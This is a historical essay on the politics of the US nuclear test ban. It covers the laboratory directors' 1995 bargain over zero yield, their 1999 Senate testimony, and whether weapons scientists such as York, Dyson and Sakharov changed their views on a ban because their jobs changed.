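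Other countries would probably have refused a 500-ton exception. The Geneva talks worked by consensus, Russia wanted a limit of tens of tons, and most of the countries taking part had no nuclear weapons to test. On 10 August 1995 France, which was about to begin a last series of up to eight tests in the Pacific, indicated that it would accept a ban with no threshold. The next day Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty at zero yield. In place of the exception, Clinton (1995) promised in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if officials could no longer certify a vital type of weapon.

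The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell denied that anyone had lost, calling the promise "a different way" of dealing with the same problem. The Pentagon could still get a test it might need, but doing so would be much harder. A president would have to withdraw publicly from a treaty, revealing to the world that an important American weapon did not work. Barker thought the debate over withdrawal would be so damaging that the Senate should ask whether the process could ever lead to a test.

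The laboratories also cared how the government defined "zero yield". Hecker pointed out that the term had no technical basis, since plutonium releases nuclear energy just by sitting on a shelf. In practice the United States took it to rule out any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, including hydronuclear ones. The laboratories could still shock plutonium with explosives in Nevada, as long as the chain reaction died out, and use lasers to produce fusion in tiny capsules. Hecker wrote that under a stricter definition "our SSMP [stewardship programme] approach falls apart", and that the laboratories could not live with one.

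### The terms of August 1995

Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, described how the laboratories came to support the decision. Paul Robinson, who ran Sandia, recalled that the White House had asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" Officials then offered provisions "one by one" to meet the directors' concerns. The result was six safeguards:

- a long-term programme of stockpile stewardship
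- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume testing
- research on detecting foreign tests
- better intelligence on foreign nuclear activities
- the president's readiness to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a vital weapon

The first four safeguards closely follow those the Joint Chiefs obtained in 1963. The sixth was new, and Robinson called it "the most important concession by far". The directors had kept insisting that without tests they might be unable to fix a serious fault. "Somewhat to our dismay," he said, the White House agreed that in such a case the president would withdraw from the treaty. Their dismay at winning the main point suggests that at least some of the directors had expected a refusal and would have preferred to keep their reason for objecting.

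The stewardship programme gave each laboratory large new machines. Livermore was to have the National Ignition Facility, whose lasers would squeeze small capsules of fuel until they fused. Los Alamos got an X-ray machine for photographing mock weapons as they implode, and Sandia had a machine that uses huge pulses of electricity to produce extreme temperatures and pressures. Los Alamos and Livermore also received the fastest computers in the world. All of these machines were useful for studying old weapons, some more directly than others. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, expected 85% of the laser facility's early experiments to concern weapon physics. Only half of those would address specific questions about weapons. The other half would try to achieve fusion, which would also show how well Livermore's scientists could predict a difficult experiment.

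The planned budget was about $4.5 billion a year for a decade. In its account of the October 1999 hearing, International Information Programs, a US government information service, quoted a figure of $28 billion spent since 1992, or about $4 billion a year. Levin's suggestion in 1997 that the stewardship programme had gone from almost no budget to more than $4 billion exaggerates the gain, because the total included work that the laboratories and factories would have done anyway. As Tarter wrote that year, stewardship "is the weapons program". None of these figures allows for inflation, and if prices rose by 2.5% a year, a flat $4.5 billion would have lost about a fifth of its value over ten years. The figures also cover the factories and the Nevada test site as well as the laboratories, so although they show that a long decline had ended, they don't show how much each laboratory's budget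 grew.

Clinton's decision also gave the directors a new official duty. Each year they had to tell the secretaries of energy and defence in writing whether the weapons were safe and reliable and whether any problem required a nuclear test. Hecker noted that nobody had previously required the laboratories to certify every weapon annually. A director who refused to certify a weapon could not order a test, because the two secretaries would have to agree that the weapon was vital and the president would then consult Congress. But a refusal would be very hard to ignore, and the White House had agreed that Congress would see any dissent.

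Clinton said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had "assured" him that they could meet the challenge. In a statement on the national laboratories later that year, Clinton (1995) said those assurances had allowed him to choose zero yield. The directors remembered saying something weaker. According to Robinson, they told the president that they would take on the job but could not guarantee success. Victor Reis, the energy official in charge of the programme, said they had called it the best chance of maintaining the weapons under a ban, provided that support continued. Clinton's public account left out these conditions, and the omission helped the case for a ban. In 1957 the president had heard a claim about the clean bomb without its limits, which had helped the case for testing.

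### What the directors told the Senate

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate did not take it up for three years. In September 1999 Senator Byron Dorgan, a Democrat, threatened to obstruct the Senate's business until it voted on the treaty. On 30 September Trent Lott, the Republican leader, offered to hold the vote almost immediately. The Armed Services Committee held its hearings on 5–7 October, and debate was to open on the 8th (Congressional Research Service 2001). Burr writes that Republican opponents forced the vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty.

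In February 1998 the three directors jointly told Clinton they were confident that stewardship would maintain the deterrent without testing, according to International Information Programs. When they testified on the last day of hearings, each attached conditions, and their tone differed a good deal.

Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, was the most hopeful. He gave the programme an "excellent chance" of success if it had strong support, though he said it was "not a sure thing". Technical work was going well, and he had seen no sign of catastrophic ageing. But the weapons needed more refurbishment than he had expected, the laser facility was late and over budget, and every year Congress and the administration had provided less money than requested.

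John Browne, who had succeeded Hecker at Los Alamos, was more worried in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999). He was confident that a fully supported programme would work, but he listed trends that were "reducing my confidence level each year": budget shortfalls, extra duties without extra money, and a growing number of faults to investigate. He also complained that the government's response to fears of espionage at the laboratories was making it harder to recruit.

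Robinson went furthest, saying that confidence in the weapons would eventually decline without tests, and that nobody could guarantee that stewardship would succeed or even prove that it had. The directors had often called stewardship the best way to maintain weapons without testing. Robinson told the senators that this was "in some sense a tautology", because the government had asked them to consider only the case of no testing. James Schlesinger, the former energy secretary, had made the same point two years earlier, when he said that nobody had asked the laboratories how to maximise confidence in the weapons because the answer would have been to test them.

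Robinson also attacked the treaty's main term, the ban at zero yield. He thought that nobody could verify it, and that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if other countries experimented up to the limit of detection and it did not. He advised the Senate to reject restrictions that allowed this, and said he would favour letting every country test up to that limit. He presented his statement as neutral on the treaty's merits, but a senator who accepted his argument could hardly vote for the treaty.

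Sandia's institutional interests alone do not explain Robinson's position. Sandia can test most of its non-nuclear parts in a laboratory, and Robinson said that a permanent ban would cause no serious difficulties for Sandia's own work if its funding continued. Livermore and Los Alamos, which were responsible for the nuclear explosives, had much more to lose from a ban, yet Tarter and Browne were more hopeful than he was. Robinson had earlier run the weapons programme at Los Alamos and negotiated verification rules with the Soviet Union, and that experience may explain his position better than his job at Sandia does.

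Senators also heard from people who supported or opposed the treaty unconditionally. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, told them that rejecting the treaty would signal "open season" for nuclear testing, according to International Information Programs (1999). Foster (1999), in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr*, opposed ratification on technical grounds, as he had opposed the 1963 treaty when he ran Livermore.

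On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, which left it 18 short of two-thirds.

### Did qualified support work as opposition?

Opponents used the laboratory directors' testimony against the treaty. In the Congressional Record, one senator described the hearings and endorsed a New York Times headline, "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety". The directors had said that it could, though two of the three had also said that the risk was probably manageable. Unqualified support from all three would have deprived the treaty's opponents of their best witnesses.

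The laboratory directors did not know whether the stewardship programme would succeed, so they could not honestly have guaranteed it. Their caution was not new. In 1997 Senator Thad Cochran reported that his staff had interviewed senior people from the laboratories and the Energy Department and found a "nearly universal" preference for delaying the treaty until stewardship was further along. If the directors had hidden such views to help the president who funded their machines, that would have been a much clearer case of capture.

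The directors' testimony probably did not decide the vote. On 4 August 1995, a week before Clinton's announcement, the Senate had voted 56 to 44 to fund the kind of small tests that he then ruled out, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, an attack on the ban. The Heritage Foundation inferred that a treaty would start with 44 supporters, and four years later it had 48. The two votes were on different questions and the Senate's membership had changed, but the opposition clearly existed long before the directors testified. Lott had also offered the vote a week before their testimony. A warmer endorsement might have won over a few doubtful Republicans, but hardly the 18 more that the treaty needed.

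### Payment or substitute?

The order of events helps to separate the two explanations.

| Date | What the laboratories said or did | What the government was offering |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Hecker turns Los Alamos towards work without tests | Up to 15 more tests |
| 1992–93 | Laboratories ask to use the 15 tests | Clinton refuses them, then orders a stewardship programme |
| August 1995 | Directors accept zero yield, with conditions | Six safeguards and long-term funding |
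| 1997 | Hecker and Tarter certify the weapons but say tests would still help | More than $4 billion a year |
| February 1998 | Directors tell Clinton they are confident | Much the same |
| October 1999 | Directors stress conditions and doubts | Less each year than the laboratories requested |

Robinson's account of August 1995 reads like a bargain that suited laboratories that had been losing money and staff. Two years later Hecker wrote that "the spirit and the excitement" were back. He also argued that replacing a full stewardship programme with an occasional test would leave the country worse off in the long run. He may well have been right, since one or two tests a year would reveal little about thousands of ageing weapons. But this was also a convenient belief for a laboratory that could now expect a large permanent programme but few tests.

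Most of the technical substitute for testing did not exist when the directors consented in 1995, so the idea that it had removed the objection fits the later record better than it fits that year. Hecker described its tools as immature even in 1997, and the directors expected to have the full set only around 2005. In 1995 they had old test data, experienced designers and a plan. The weapons have since lasted much better than Livermore predicted in 1987, but nobody could have known that when Clinton made his decision.

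The directors' technical opinions mostly did not change after the money arrived, which suggests that the government had not bought them. In 1997 Senator Jon Kyl asked both design laboratories why they had changed their long-held view that testing was essential. Hecker answered that they had not. He said testing was still the most effective method, but once the president had decided to stop, the laboratory had a duty to do the best it could without it. He told Kyl that one or two tests a year of up to 10 kilotons would be useful for checking the new tools. Tarter put the minimum useful size for that purpose at 500 tons, the same figure the Pentagon had given in 1995. He said the main change was in the laboratory's mission, because nobody was asking for new weapons any more. Barker, whose laboratory had gained as much as any, told the senators that he would resume regular tests.

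The government's concessions seem to have secured the laboratories' cooperation more than they changed the laboratories' judgement. The directors agreed to support an end to testing but kept saying in public that they would not have chosen it. The concession they valued most brought them no money. Hecker changed course in 1992, before any payment, but that does not make the change disinterested, because a laboratory that could no longer test needed other work.

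The shift between 1998 and 1999 is more awkward for the directors. Their confidence fell as their budgets fell short, as one would expect if they were using it partly to ask for money. But a director who needs a machine to find faults has good reason to be less confident when the machine is late, and Browne and Tarter were also finding more wrong with the weapons than they had expected. The directors still certified the stockpile every year, even when they complained, although refusing would have been the strongest way to press for money. The minutes of the August 1995 discussions would be better evidence, particularly if they showed whether the directors would have accepted the sixth safeguard without the new machines, or the machines without the safeguard.

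### The laboratories after Trump's order

The 1995 settlement has outlasted the Senate's rejection of the treaty, but it has no firm legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by groups that support the ban, notes that 187 countries have signed the treaty. It is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

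In October 2025, President Trump called for tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He addressed the order to the Pentagon, although the Energy Department and its laboratories carry out nuclear tests. The arms-control analysts Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order followed Russian trials of a nuclear-powered missile and a torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Trump might therefore have meant missile tests, which the Pentagon already conducts regularly. Vice President JD Vance then said that sometimes "you've got to test" the arsenal to make sure it works, but added that it did. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of "resuming testing" in cooperation with the Energy Department. The energy secretary settled the immediate question by saying that the tests would involve no nuclear explosions, though his statement did not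 bind anyone later.

Under the 1995 procedure, a case for testing would begin when a laboratory director could no longer certify a weapon. Trump instead cited other countries' testing programmes, which the directors' annual letters do not cover. A president who wanted to test for that reason would not need the directors to find a fault. The laboratories would gain the work of carrying out the tests, but they would also have to explain to Congress why it should keep paying for a substitute for testing.

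The larger change in their position so far has come from the factories. In 1999 Robinson told the senators that leaving weapons production out of the safeguards was "likely an error on our part". Brandon Williams, who now heads the agency that oversees the laboratories, agrees that production was neglected. *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026) reports that he called the science of stewardship essential but said it had come "at the expense of production". He is expanding the manufacture of plutonium pits and modernised warheads, and he describes his agency as "a production organization". The scientists who accepted stewardship in exchange for an end to testing now have to compete with the factories for money. Williams wants more weapons and has said that he would not advise testing them.

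## Which insiders came to support a ban, and what had changed in their lives?

The directors who accepted an end to testing in 1995 would not have chosen it, but from the late 1950s a number of weapons scientists came to want a ban. If their views changed when they changed jobs, that would be one sign of capture. Most of the evidence about when their views changed comes from their own accounts, often given 30 or 40 years later. People who have changed their minds tend to remember the change as neater than it was, so the few documents from the time are stronger evidence.

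### York and the two weeks

Herbert York was a protégé of Ernest Lawrence, who picked him to set up Livermore when York was about 30. In *Interview with Herbert F. York* (York 2007), recorded in 2004, he called the tie between them "almost a father-son relation". In a 2003 talk published by IGCC (2022), a University of California institute, York recalled starting with about 40 physicists, most of them graduate students finishing their degrees.

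In March 1958 York left Livermore for the Pentagon, where he soon took charge of all defence research. Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes Teller's 1987 claim that within two weeks of taking the new job, York "changed his mind about what the laboratory should be attempting to do". Teller was describing York's opinion of Livermore's programme, not of a test ban, and he was writing 29 years later about a man he had long opposed. His remark is therefore weak evidence that York changed his views on a ban too quickly for new evidence to be a likely cause.

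The dates also suggest an earlier influence. York had joined PSAC in late 1957 and Bethe's panel in January 1958, while he was still running Livermore, so he had spent months among people who took a ban seriously before he changed employers. PSAC supported a halt in April, a few weeks after his move. York said in 2004 that as a member of PSAC he had thought a ban was compatible with national security.

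Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* goes further, saying York urged Eisenhower to accept Khrushchev's offer of a moratorium that March. PSAC as a whole was more cautious and ruled out halting testing before the Hardtack series because the AEC and the Pentagon would never have agreed.

York wrote that he saw nuclear weapons differently after he left Livermore for the Pentagon. Part of the reason was his new job. As a laboratory director, he had been responsible for making his own designs work, but now he had to compare everything the armed services wanted. They were building six kinds of missile when he believed three would do. He also came to know Eisenhower, who worried about the arms race and distrusted people who oversold new weapons.

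York's view of the technology changed more slowly. He said that everyone who started Livermore believed there were breakthroughs waiting to be found, and that twenty years later he no longer believed this. If he was right, the country would have given up much less under a ban than he had once supposed. The Week's obituary, *Herbert York*, also describes a gradual change.

According to a summary of his 1987 memoir, *Making weapons, talking peace*, York left Washington in 1961 after a heart attack and a change of administration. He returned to the University of California, which also managed Livermore, so he had the same formal employer as in 1957 but no longer designed bombs. He supported the limited treaty in August 1963. In October 1964 he and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, argued publicly for stopping underground tests too, in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*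 (1964). By then York had been out of Livermore for more than six years.

York was a less complete convert than this suggests. In *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004*, York (2007) described a letter he had written to Harold Brown, then secretary of defense. Brown had asked about Bradbury and Garwin's claim that the country could maintain its weapons without tests. York replied that they were right technically, but that the people responsible for national security could not live with the uncertainty and would eventually demand more tests. He dated his letter to 1977, but he may well have been off by a year, since Bradbury and Garwin wrote to Carter in August 1978. The later date would also fit his memory of becoming chief negotiator about a year after writing, because The Week puts the appointment in 1979.

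Officials at the arms-control agency disliked the letter, and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, worried that York did not really favour a ban. York said he thought a ban was a good idea and worth trying for, but in his calmer moments he had never believed it could be achieved. He had tried to interest Brown in a quota of perhaps three tests a year, but found no support from those who wanted to test, who thought it a nuisance, or from supporters of a ban, who thought it too weak.

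### Lawrence at Geneva

In June 1957 Lawrence went with Teller to tell Eisenhower that testing must continue. A year later, in the same job as head of his laboratory at Berkeley, he went to Geneva as one of the American scientists at the Conference of Experts. That September, Robert Bacher, a physicist and fellow delegate, reported that after a week or two the Americans were in "full and cordial agreement" on the essentials of their position. Bethe remembered in 1996 that "Lawrence surprised us" by being willing to accept a ban.

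The Americans feared that the Soviet scientists might walk out, and Lawrence prepared a statement to dissuade them. According to Brown, it appealed to the spirit of science and to the Nobel Prize winners on both sides. The Soviets stayed, so he never delivered it. Lawrence fell ill before the conference ended and died on 27 August, six days after it closed.

Lawrence had wanted to meet Soviet scientists for years. In May 1956 he told Harold Stassen that the government should encourage exchanges to break down the Iron Curtain, and that they might produce more intelligence than a very limited inspection system would. A private fund paid for him to entertain Russian visitors at Berkeley. Chick Hayward, an admiral who knew Lawrence, recalled that he was interested in the test ban "because he wanted to talk with the Russians".

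Lawrence may therefore have gone to Geneva for the conversation and found that he could accept an agreement. He may also have thought he was only settling a technical question, since the conference was about detection and nobody there had to vote on a ban. There is no sign that he had come to regret his weapons work. In a 2005 lecture for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, York recalled that when Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, said that physicists had known sin, Lawrence answered that he had never done anything in physics that caused him to know sin.

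Teller was less impressed by the delegation and complained to Strauss in December that its members had misjudged how easily stations could detect underground tests. Lawrence had died by then, so nobody knows whether the new Hardtack data would have made him return to his old position.

### Sakharov and the Soviet laboratories

Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned against nuclear tests while he was still helping to prepare them. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, asked him for an article attacking the American "clean bomb". Sakharov calculated the harm from radioactive carbon, which even a clean bomb produces when its neutrons strike nitrogen in the air. He estimated that each megaton would eventually result in about 10,000 victims, spread over thousands of years. His estimate assumed that harm is proportional to dose even when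 the dose is minute, which nobody can check by experiment. Sakharov accepted that the estimate applied to Soviet bombs as much as to American ones.

The article appeared in 1958. That year, by his later account, Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to ask Khrushchev not to resume tests after a short Soviet pause, and Khrushchev refused. In July 1961, when Khrushchev told the weapons scientists that the moratorium was about to end, Sakharov passed him a note objecting. Khrushchev told him in front of the other scientists to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then went back to work on the 50-megaton bomb. In 1962 he tried to stop the second of two very similar tests, one for each of the rival Soviet design laboratories, and failed again.

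Sakharov's view of testing changed after he made a calculation at an official's request and took the result seriously. His job, secret knowledge and privileges had stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. He had not become a pacifist, and he still believed that his country needed the bomb. He wrote his memoirs much later, but the 1958 article confirms the order of events.

Few of his colleagues seem to have agreed with him. York recalled that at meetings after the Cold War, Russian weapons scientists doubted that the United States could maintain its stockpile without tests and were certain that they could not maintain their own. He thought they were much more hostile to a ban than the Americans. The Soviet military had not wanted a ban during Carter's presidency either. York (2007), in *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 22, 2004*, said he had asked the Soviets why they were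 negotiating anyway and was told that Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, wanted a ban to discourage other countries from building bombs.

The Soviet Union had much the same division between weapons scientists and diplomats, even though its laboratories had no University of California contract and no Congress to lobby. They still had rivals, and they had programmes and standing to protect. Their scientists may also have been right about their own weapons, in which case their knowledge would explain their view just as well as their interests do.

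### Dyson, Taylor and the bomb-powered spaceship

The physicist Freeman Dyson had an unusually direct stake in testing. In 1958 he took a year's leave from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to work on Project Orion, General Atomic's plan to propel a spaceship by setting off nuclear bombs behind it. In *Discussion with Bethe and Teller on the nuclear test ban*, a 1998 recording, Dyson said he was "definitely against the test ban" in those years and argued with Bethe about it. He thought this was inevitable, since Orion could not fly without nuclear explosions. In 1960 he opposed a ban in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that important new kinds of nuclear weapons were still possible.

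He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he had to decide whether to support the test ban treaty. In Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, he gives two explanations for supporting it. The first is that the treaty "was what the Disarmament Agency was about". The second is that he plotted the number of tests per year since 1945 and found that it had doubled about every three years. He thought this was because each test took three years to prepare and raised two new questions, each needing another test. He concluded that only a ban could stop the growth.

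Dyson's graph was a poor forecast. If American tests had doubled every three years from the 47 in 1963, there would have been 188 in 1969, but the United States averaged about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970, even though the treaty allowed underground tests. His other explanation, that his employer's purpose settled the matter, is more striking because few people admit this so cheerfully. He opposed a ban while working on Orion and supported one while working for the disarmament agency.

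Yet Dyson knew that a ban would threaten Orion. An exemption for peaceful explosions might have kept the ship legal, and he followed the dispute over it from the agency while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow. He fought for the treaty anyway, although he had already begun to doubt that the public would accept the ship's fallout. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reproduces his account of a meeting of its council, where he argued that other questions were "hundreds of times more important" than a test ban.

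Theodore Taylor, who had started Orion, took much longer to support a ban. He wrote in *Support of Proposition One* (1994) that he had "enthusiastically" designed new weapons at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1956, then worked at General Atomic until 1964. For the next two years he ran the Pentagon's research on the effects of nuclear explosions. By his own later account, he opposed a ban on underground tests while he was there and would have welcomed a return to atmospheric tests. He thought the country knew far too little about whether its missiles would survive a nuclear attack. Supporters of a ban were saying in public that weapon design had reached a plateau. Taylor knew this was wrong, but he could explain why only in secret memoranda.

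During the same two years, Taylor turned against nuclear weapons in general. The Vietnam War alarmed him, as did the way officials hid bad news from their superiors and from Congress. In *Ted Taylor's Interview*, he describes coming to distrust the secrecy and lying. He left in 1966 to work on keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands, but he seems to have been slow to support a test ban. The clearest dated evidence of his support is an article the Federation of American Scientists published in December 1986 under the heading *Third Generation Nuclear Weapons and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The article warned that more testing would lead to new and dangerous weapons.

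Taylor's technical opinion had hardly changed in 20 years. He had always thought that designers could still make large advances, but he saw this as a reason to keep testing in the 1960s and a reason to stop in 1986. York believed nearly the opposite. He called the idea of third-generation weapons, such as the X-ray laser, "just nonsense", and that was one reason he thought the country could do without tests. The two men supported a ban despite contradictory judgements about the physics, so their agreement is weak evidence that either judgement was right.

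### Advisers who had little to leave

Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist born in Kyiv, had fought against the Bolsheviks as a young man. At wartime Los Alamos he led the work on the explosives that squeeze a bomb's plutonium. He then returned to Harvard, joined PSAC in 1957 and succeeded Killian as Eisenhower's science adviser in 1959. He backed the 1963 treaty and later campaigned for arms control. His career has no sharp turning point that can be dated. He had left the laboratory a dozen years before a ban became a serious proposal, and when he took up the question he had access to secret information but no longer had a weapons programme to run.

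He also belonged to a circle of scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that drew in others. York's interviewer said that Richard Garwin, who had turned the idea of the hydrogen bomb into a practical design, had described a similar experience. Garwin was working for IBM when he joined an advisory group and met Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty, who were trying to influence policy. York had never heard this from Garwin but found it entirely plausible. Bridger finds in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that many leading physicists used their influence after Sputnik to press for arms control, and treats the 1963 treaty as the high point of that effort. A newcomer to these committees would have met new arguments and new friends at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments or the friendships changed his mind.

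In Britain, Solly Zuckerman had even weaker ties to the weapons laboratories, having never worked at Aldermaston, the British one. He was a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing in the Second World War, and he became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in 1960. He favoured a test ban and went to Moscow with the British delegation in July 1963. By 1980 he was arguing publicly that weapons scientists drove the arms race by proposing devices that soldiers then found a need for. Aldermaston's scientists, like their American counterparts, generally wanted to go on testing.

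But William Penney was still Aldermaston's director in the summer of 1958, when he proposed the compromise network of control posts that let the Geneva experts agree. He may just have been fair-minded. He also had less to lose than an American director, because Britain had signed an agreement with the United States in July that would give it access to American weapon designs.

### People who stayed where they were

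John Foster opposed the 1963 treaty while he was director of Livermore, and he opposed the 1996 treaty more than three decades after leaving. In between, he ran defence research at the Pentagon, as York and Brown had. The three men's careers were very similar up to that point, but holding the Pentagon post did not lead Foster to support a ban.

Paul Robinson and York both ran weapons programmes and then negotiated with the Soviet Union about testing. York negotiated for a complete ban under Carter, while Robinson worked on rules for verifying the threshold limit under Reagan, whose government did not want a complete ban. In 1999 Robinson still doubted that anyone could verify a zero-yield ban. Negotiating evidently did not make a scientist more favourable to a ban, though it may matter which treaty he was sent to negotiate.

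Brown supported the 1963 treaty, which left underground testing legal, and in 1978 raised doubts about Carter's ban, which would have ended it. He could have held the same opinion throughout, that the country could accept limits but should keep some tests. None of these careers shows a clear move from supporting a complete ban to opposing one. That absence may mean less than it seems to, because historians seek out converts and converts write memoirs, while people whose views stayed the same have less to tell.

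Norris Bradbury changed his position gradually. He wanted tests to continue in 1957, but in January 1958 he complained to the AEC that the military had begun telling Los Alamos what to make, whereas during the war, he wrote, "We told them!" He feared that the laboratory would become a factory that boasted of new models every year, like a car company that had changed only the fenders. So he already doubted the value of many new designs while he was in charge of producing them. He was still director when he supported the limited treaty in 1963. In 1978, eight years after he retired, he signed the letter saying that the country could do without tests altogether. Retirement may have changed his judgement, or only made it easier to say what he thought. Kidder and DeWitt spoke up while they still worked at Livermore, so retirement can't explain why they did.

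### What it cost them

The insiders all knew what had happened to Oppenheimer. Von Hippel (2024) notes in *Not just Oppenheimer* that his career as a government adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. York thought the advice was technically honest, but it revived suspicions about Oppenheimer's left-wing connections. York pointed out that officials could have let Oppenheimer's clearance lapse. They withdrew it to make sure he never came back as a consultant.

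Supporters of a test ban mostly escaped that treatment.

| Scientist | What he kept | What he lost or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| York | University career, government posts, official honours | Some trust on both sides |
| Dyson | Post at Princeton, secret advisory work | His hopes for Orion |
| Kistiakowsky | Harvard professorship | Pentagon advisory work, by his own choice, in 1968 |
| Taylor | Standing as an expert on nuclear materials | Weapons work, by his own choice |
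| Zuckerman | Government posts, then a peerage | Nothing obvious |
| Sakharov | Job and privileges until 1968 | Secret work in 1968, freedom of movement in 1980 |

York did particularly well. Livermore named a postdoctoral fellowship after him, and he received the Fermi Award, one of the U.S. Department of Energy's highest honours. The department's *Herbert F. York, 2000* praises him for taking positions on scientific rather than political grounds. In *Interview with Richard Garwin*, Garwin describes consulting for PSAC under Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon.

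These men had secure places to go, and most of them took a public stand only after they had left the laboratories. Their experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a young designer with a mortgage in Livermore. Changing sides did not always damage friendships. Dyson said that after he changed his mind he argued with Teller about the ban "without any kind of acrimony". Bethe met more hostility. In 1961 he joined an air force committee on the Soviet tests, and by Taylor's account one member attacked him so fiercely over his earlier reluctance about the hydrogen bomb that the meeting ended. Bethe signed the committee's alarming report and then withdrew his name. Taylor was relieved but remembered the other members as furious.

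Sakharov suffered far worse consequences than any of the Americans, though not at first. In 1962, less than a year after Khrushchev rebuked him for opposing tests, the Soviet government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour for the third time. It took him off secret work in 1968, after his essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West appeared abroad.

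## What predicted which side an insider took?

According to Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, Edward Teller told him on 4 October 1958 that scientists on both sides of the test ban debate agreed about the facts but interpreted them differently. Teller said that in individual cases the difference came largely from "motivation". Two months later he gave an example, which Strauss wrote down. Teller said that Isidor Rabi, Hans Bethe and the physicist Robert Bacher were the "prime movers" of a halt to testing, that they had "bitterly opposed" the hydrogen bomb, and that their advice had been "invariably wrong".

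Teller contradicted his own view that everyone agreed about the facts when he reminded Strauss of his July complaint that the American scientists at Geneva had "inaccurate knowledge" of how easily stations could detect underground tests. His explanation that motives divided the experts is still worth testing, on him as well as on his opponents. If it is right, a scientist's job, past or opinions should predict which side he took.

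### Fifteen insiders

The table covers fifteen Americans with access to classified weapons information who took a known position on testing between 1957 and 1987. Seven directed Los Alamos or Livermore and played a large part in the disputes, and an eighth, Lawrence, was a founder of Livermore. The other seven are the best-known insiders who disagreed with the laboratories' leaders, so the table cannot show how common such disagreement was. It leaves out the directors of the 1990s, who had to work without tests after the government stopped them. "Junior" means the person had no real say in the hydrogen-bomb decision of 1949–50, and a dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

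| Insider | Post when speaking | Dependence on testing | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | View of the Soviet Union | Other standing or information | Position on a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller | Livermore director, 1958 | High | For | Would cheat to gain a lead | Fame; access to officials | Against |
| Lawrence | Head of Berkeley laboratory, 1957–58 | Some, through Livermore | For | Would refuse inspectors; contact might help | Nobel Prize | Against, then open to one |
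| Bradbury | Los Alamos director to 1970; retired, 1978 | High, then none | Continued the work but put fission bombs first | Its bombs were already big enough | 25 years' record as director | Against; for the 1963 treaty; by 1978, tests unnecessary |
| York | Livermore director to 1958; then Pentagon, university | High, then low | Junior | Arms race the greater danger | PSAC; university | For, but doubted it was achievable |
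| Brown | Livermore director, 1960–61; Pentagon, 1963 and 1978 | High, then low | Junior | Large tests above ground would be caught | Government office | For the 1963 treaty; doubtful about a complete ban |
| Foster | Livermore director, 1963 | High | Junior | — | Later, the Pentagon | Against |
| Agnew | Los Alamos director, 1977–78 | High | Junior | Should cut its forces first | Flew on the Hiroshima mission | Against |
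| Batzel | Livermore director, 1977–78 | High | Junior | Should make its terms clear first | Mainly the laboratory | Against |
| Bethe | Professor and White House adviser, 1958 | Low | Against | More likely to quit openly than cheat | University; PSAC | For |
| Rabi | Professor and White House adviser, 1957 | Low | Against | Had more to gain from further tests | Nobel Prize | For |
| Seaborg | AEC chairman, 1961–71 | High, through the agency | Reluctantly for | Khrushchev wanted a ban | Nobel Prize | For |
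| Mark | Retired from Los Alamos, 1978 | None | Led theory at Los Alamos; stand unclear | — | 26 years leading theory | Tests unnecessary |
| Garwin | IBM physicist and consultant, 1978 | Low | Junior | — | IBM; White House advice | Tests unnecessary |
| DeWitt | Livermore theorist, 1983 | Indirect | Not yet in the field | Had kept to the 150-kiloton limit | Research on plasmas | For |
| Kidder | Livermore physicist, 1987 | Some | Not yet in the field | — | Backing in Congress | For |

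### In office and out of it

None of the seven directors publicly supported a complete ban while running a design laboratory. An explanation based on employment would predict this, but so would the simpler explanation that the people who appointed directors chose believers in weapons work.

The chairmen of the AEC took different positions on a test ban, although all of them were responsible for the same laboratories. Strauss fought a ban for years. His successor, McCone, also had doubts about one, but in December 1958 John Morse of the AEC told Strauss that McCone had apparently given up the fight. Seaborg, the next chairman, favoured a complete ban, and DeWitt (1983), in *Debate on a comprehensive*, wrote that Seaborg still favoured one 20 years later. The agency needed tests as much in 1963 as in 1957, but the president was now Kennedy, who wanted a ban and had appointed a chairman who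 wanted one too.

Bradbury and Foster are a closer comparison because in August 1963 both ran design laboratories under the same agency and university, and both knew the secret data. Bradbury supported the limited treaty and Foster opposed it, so holding a director's post cannot explain the difference.

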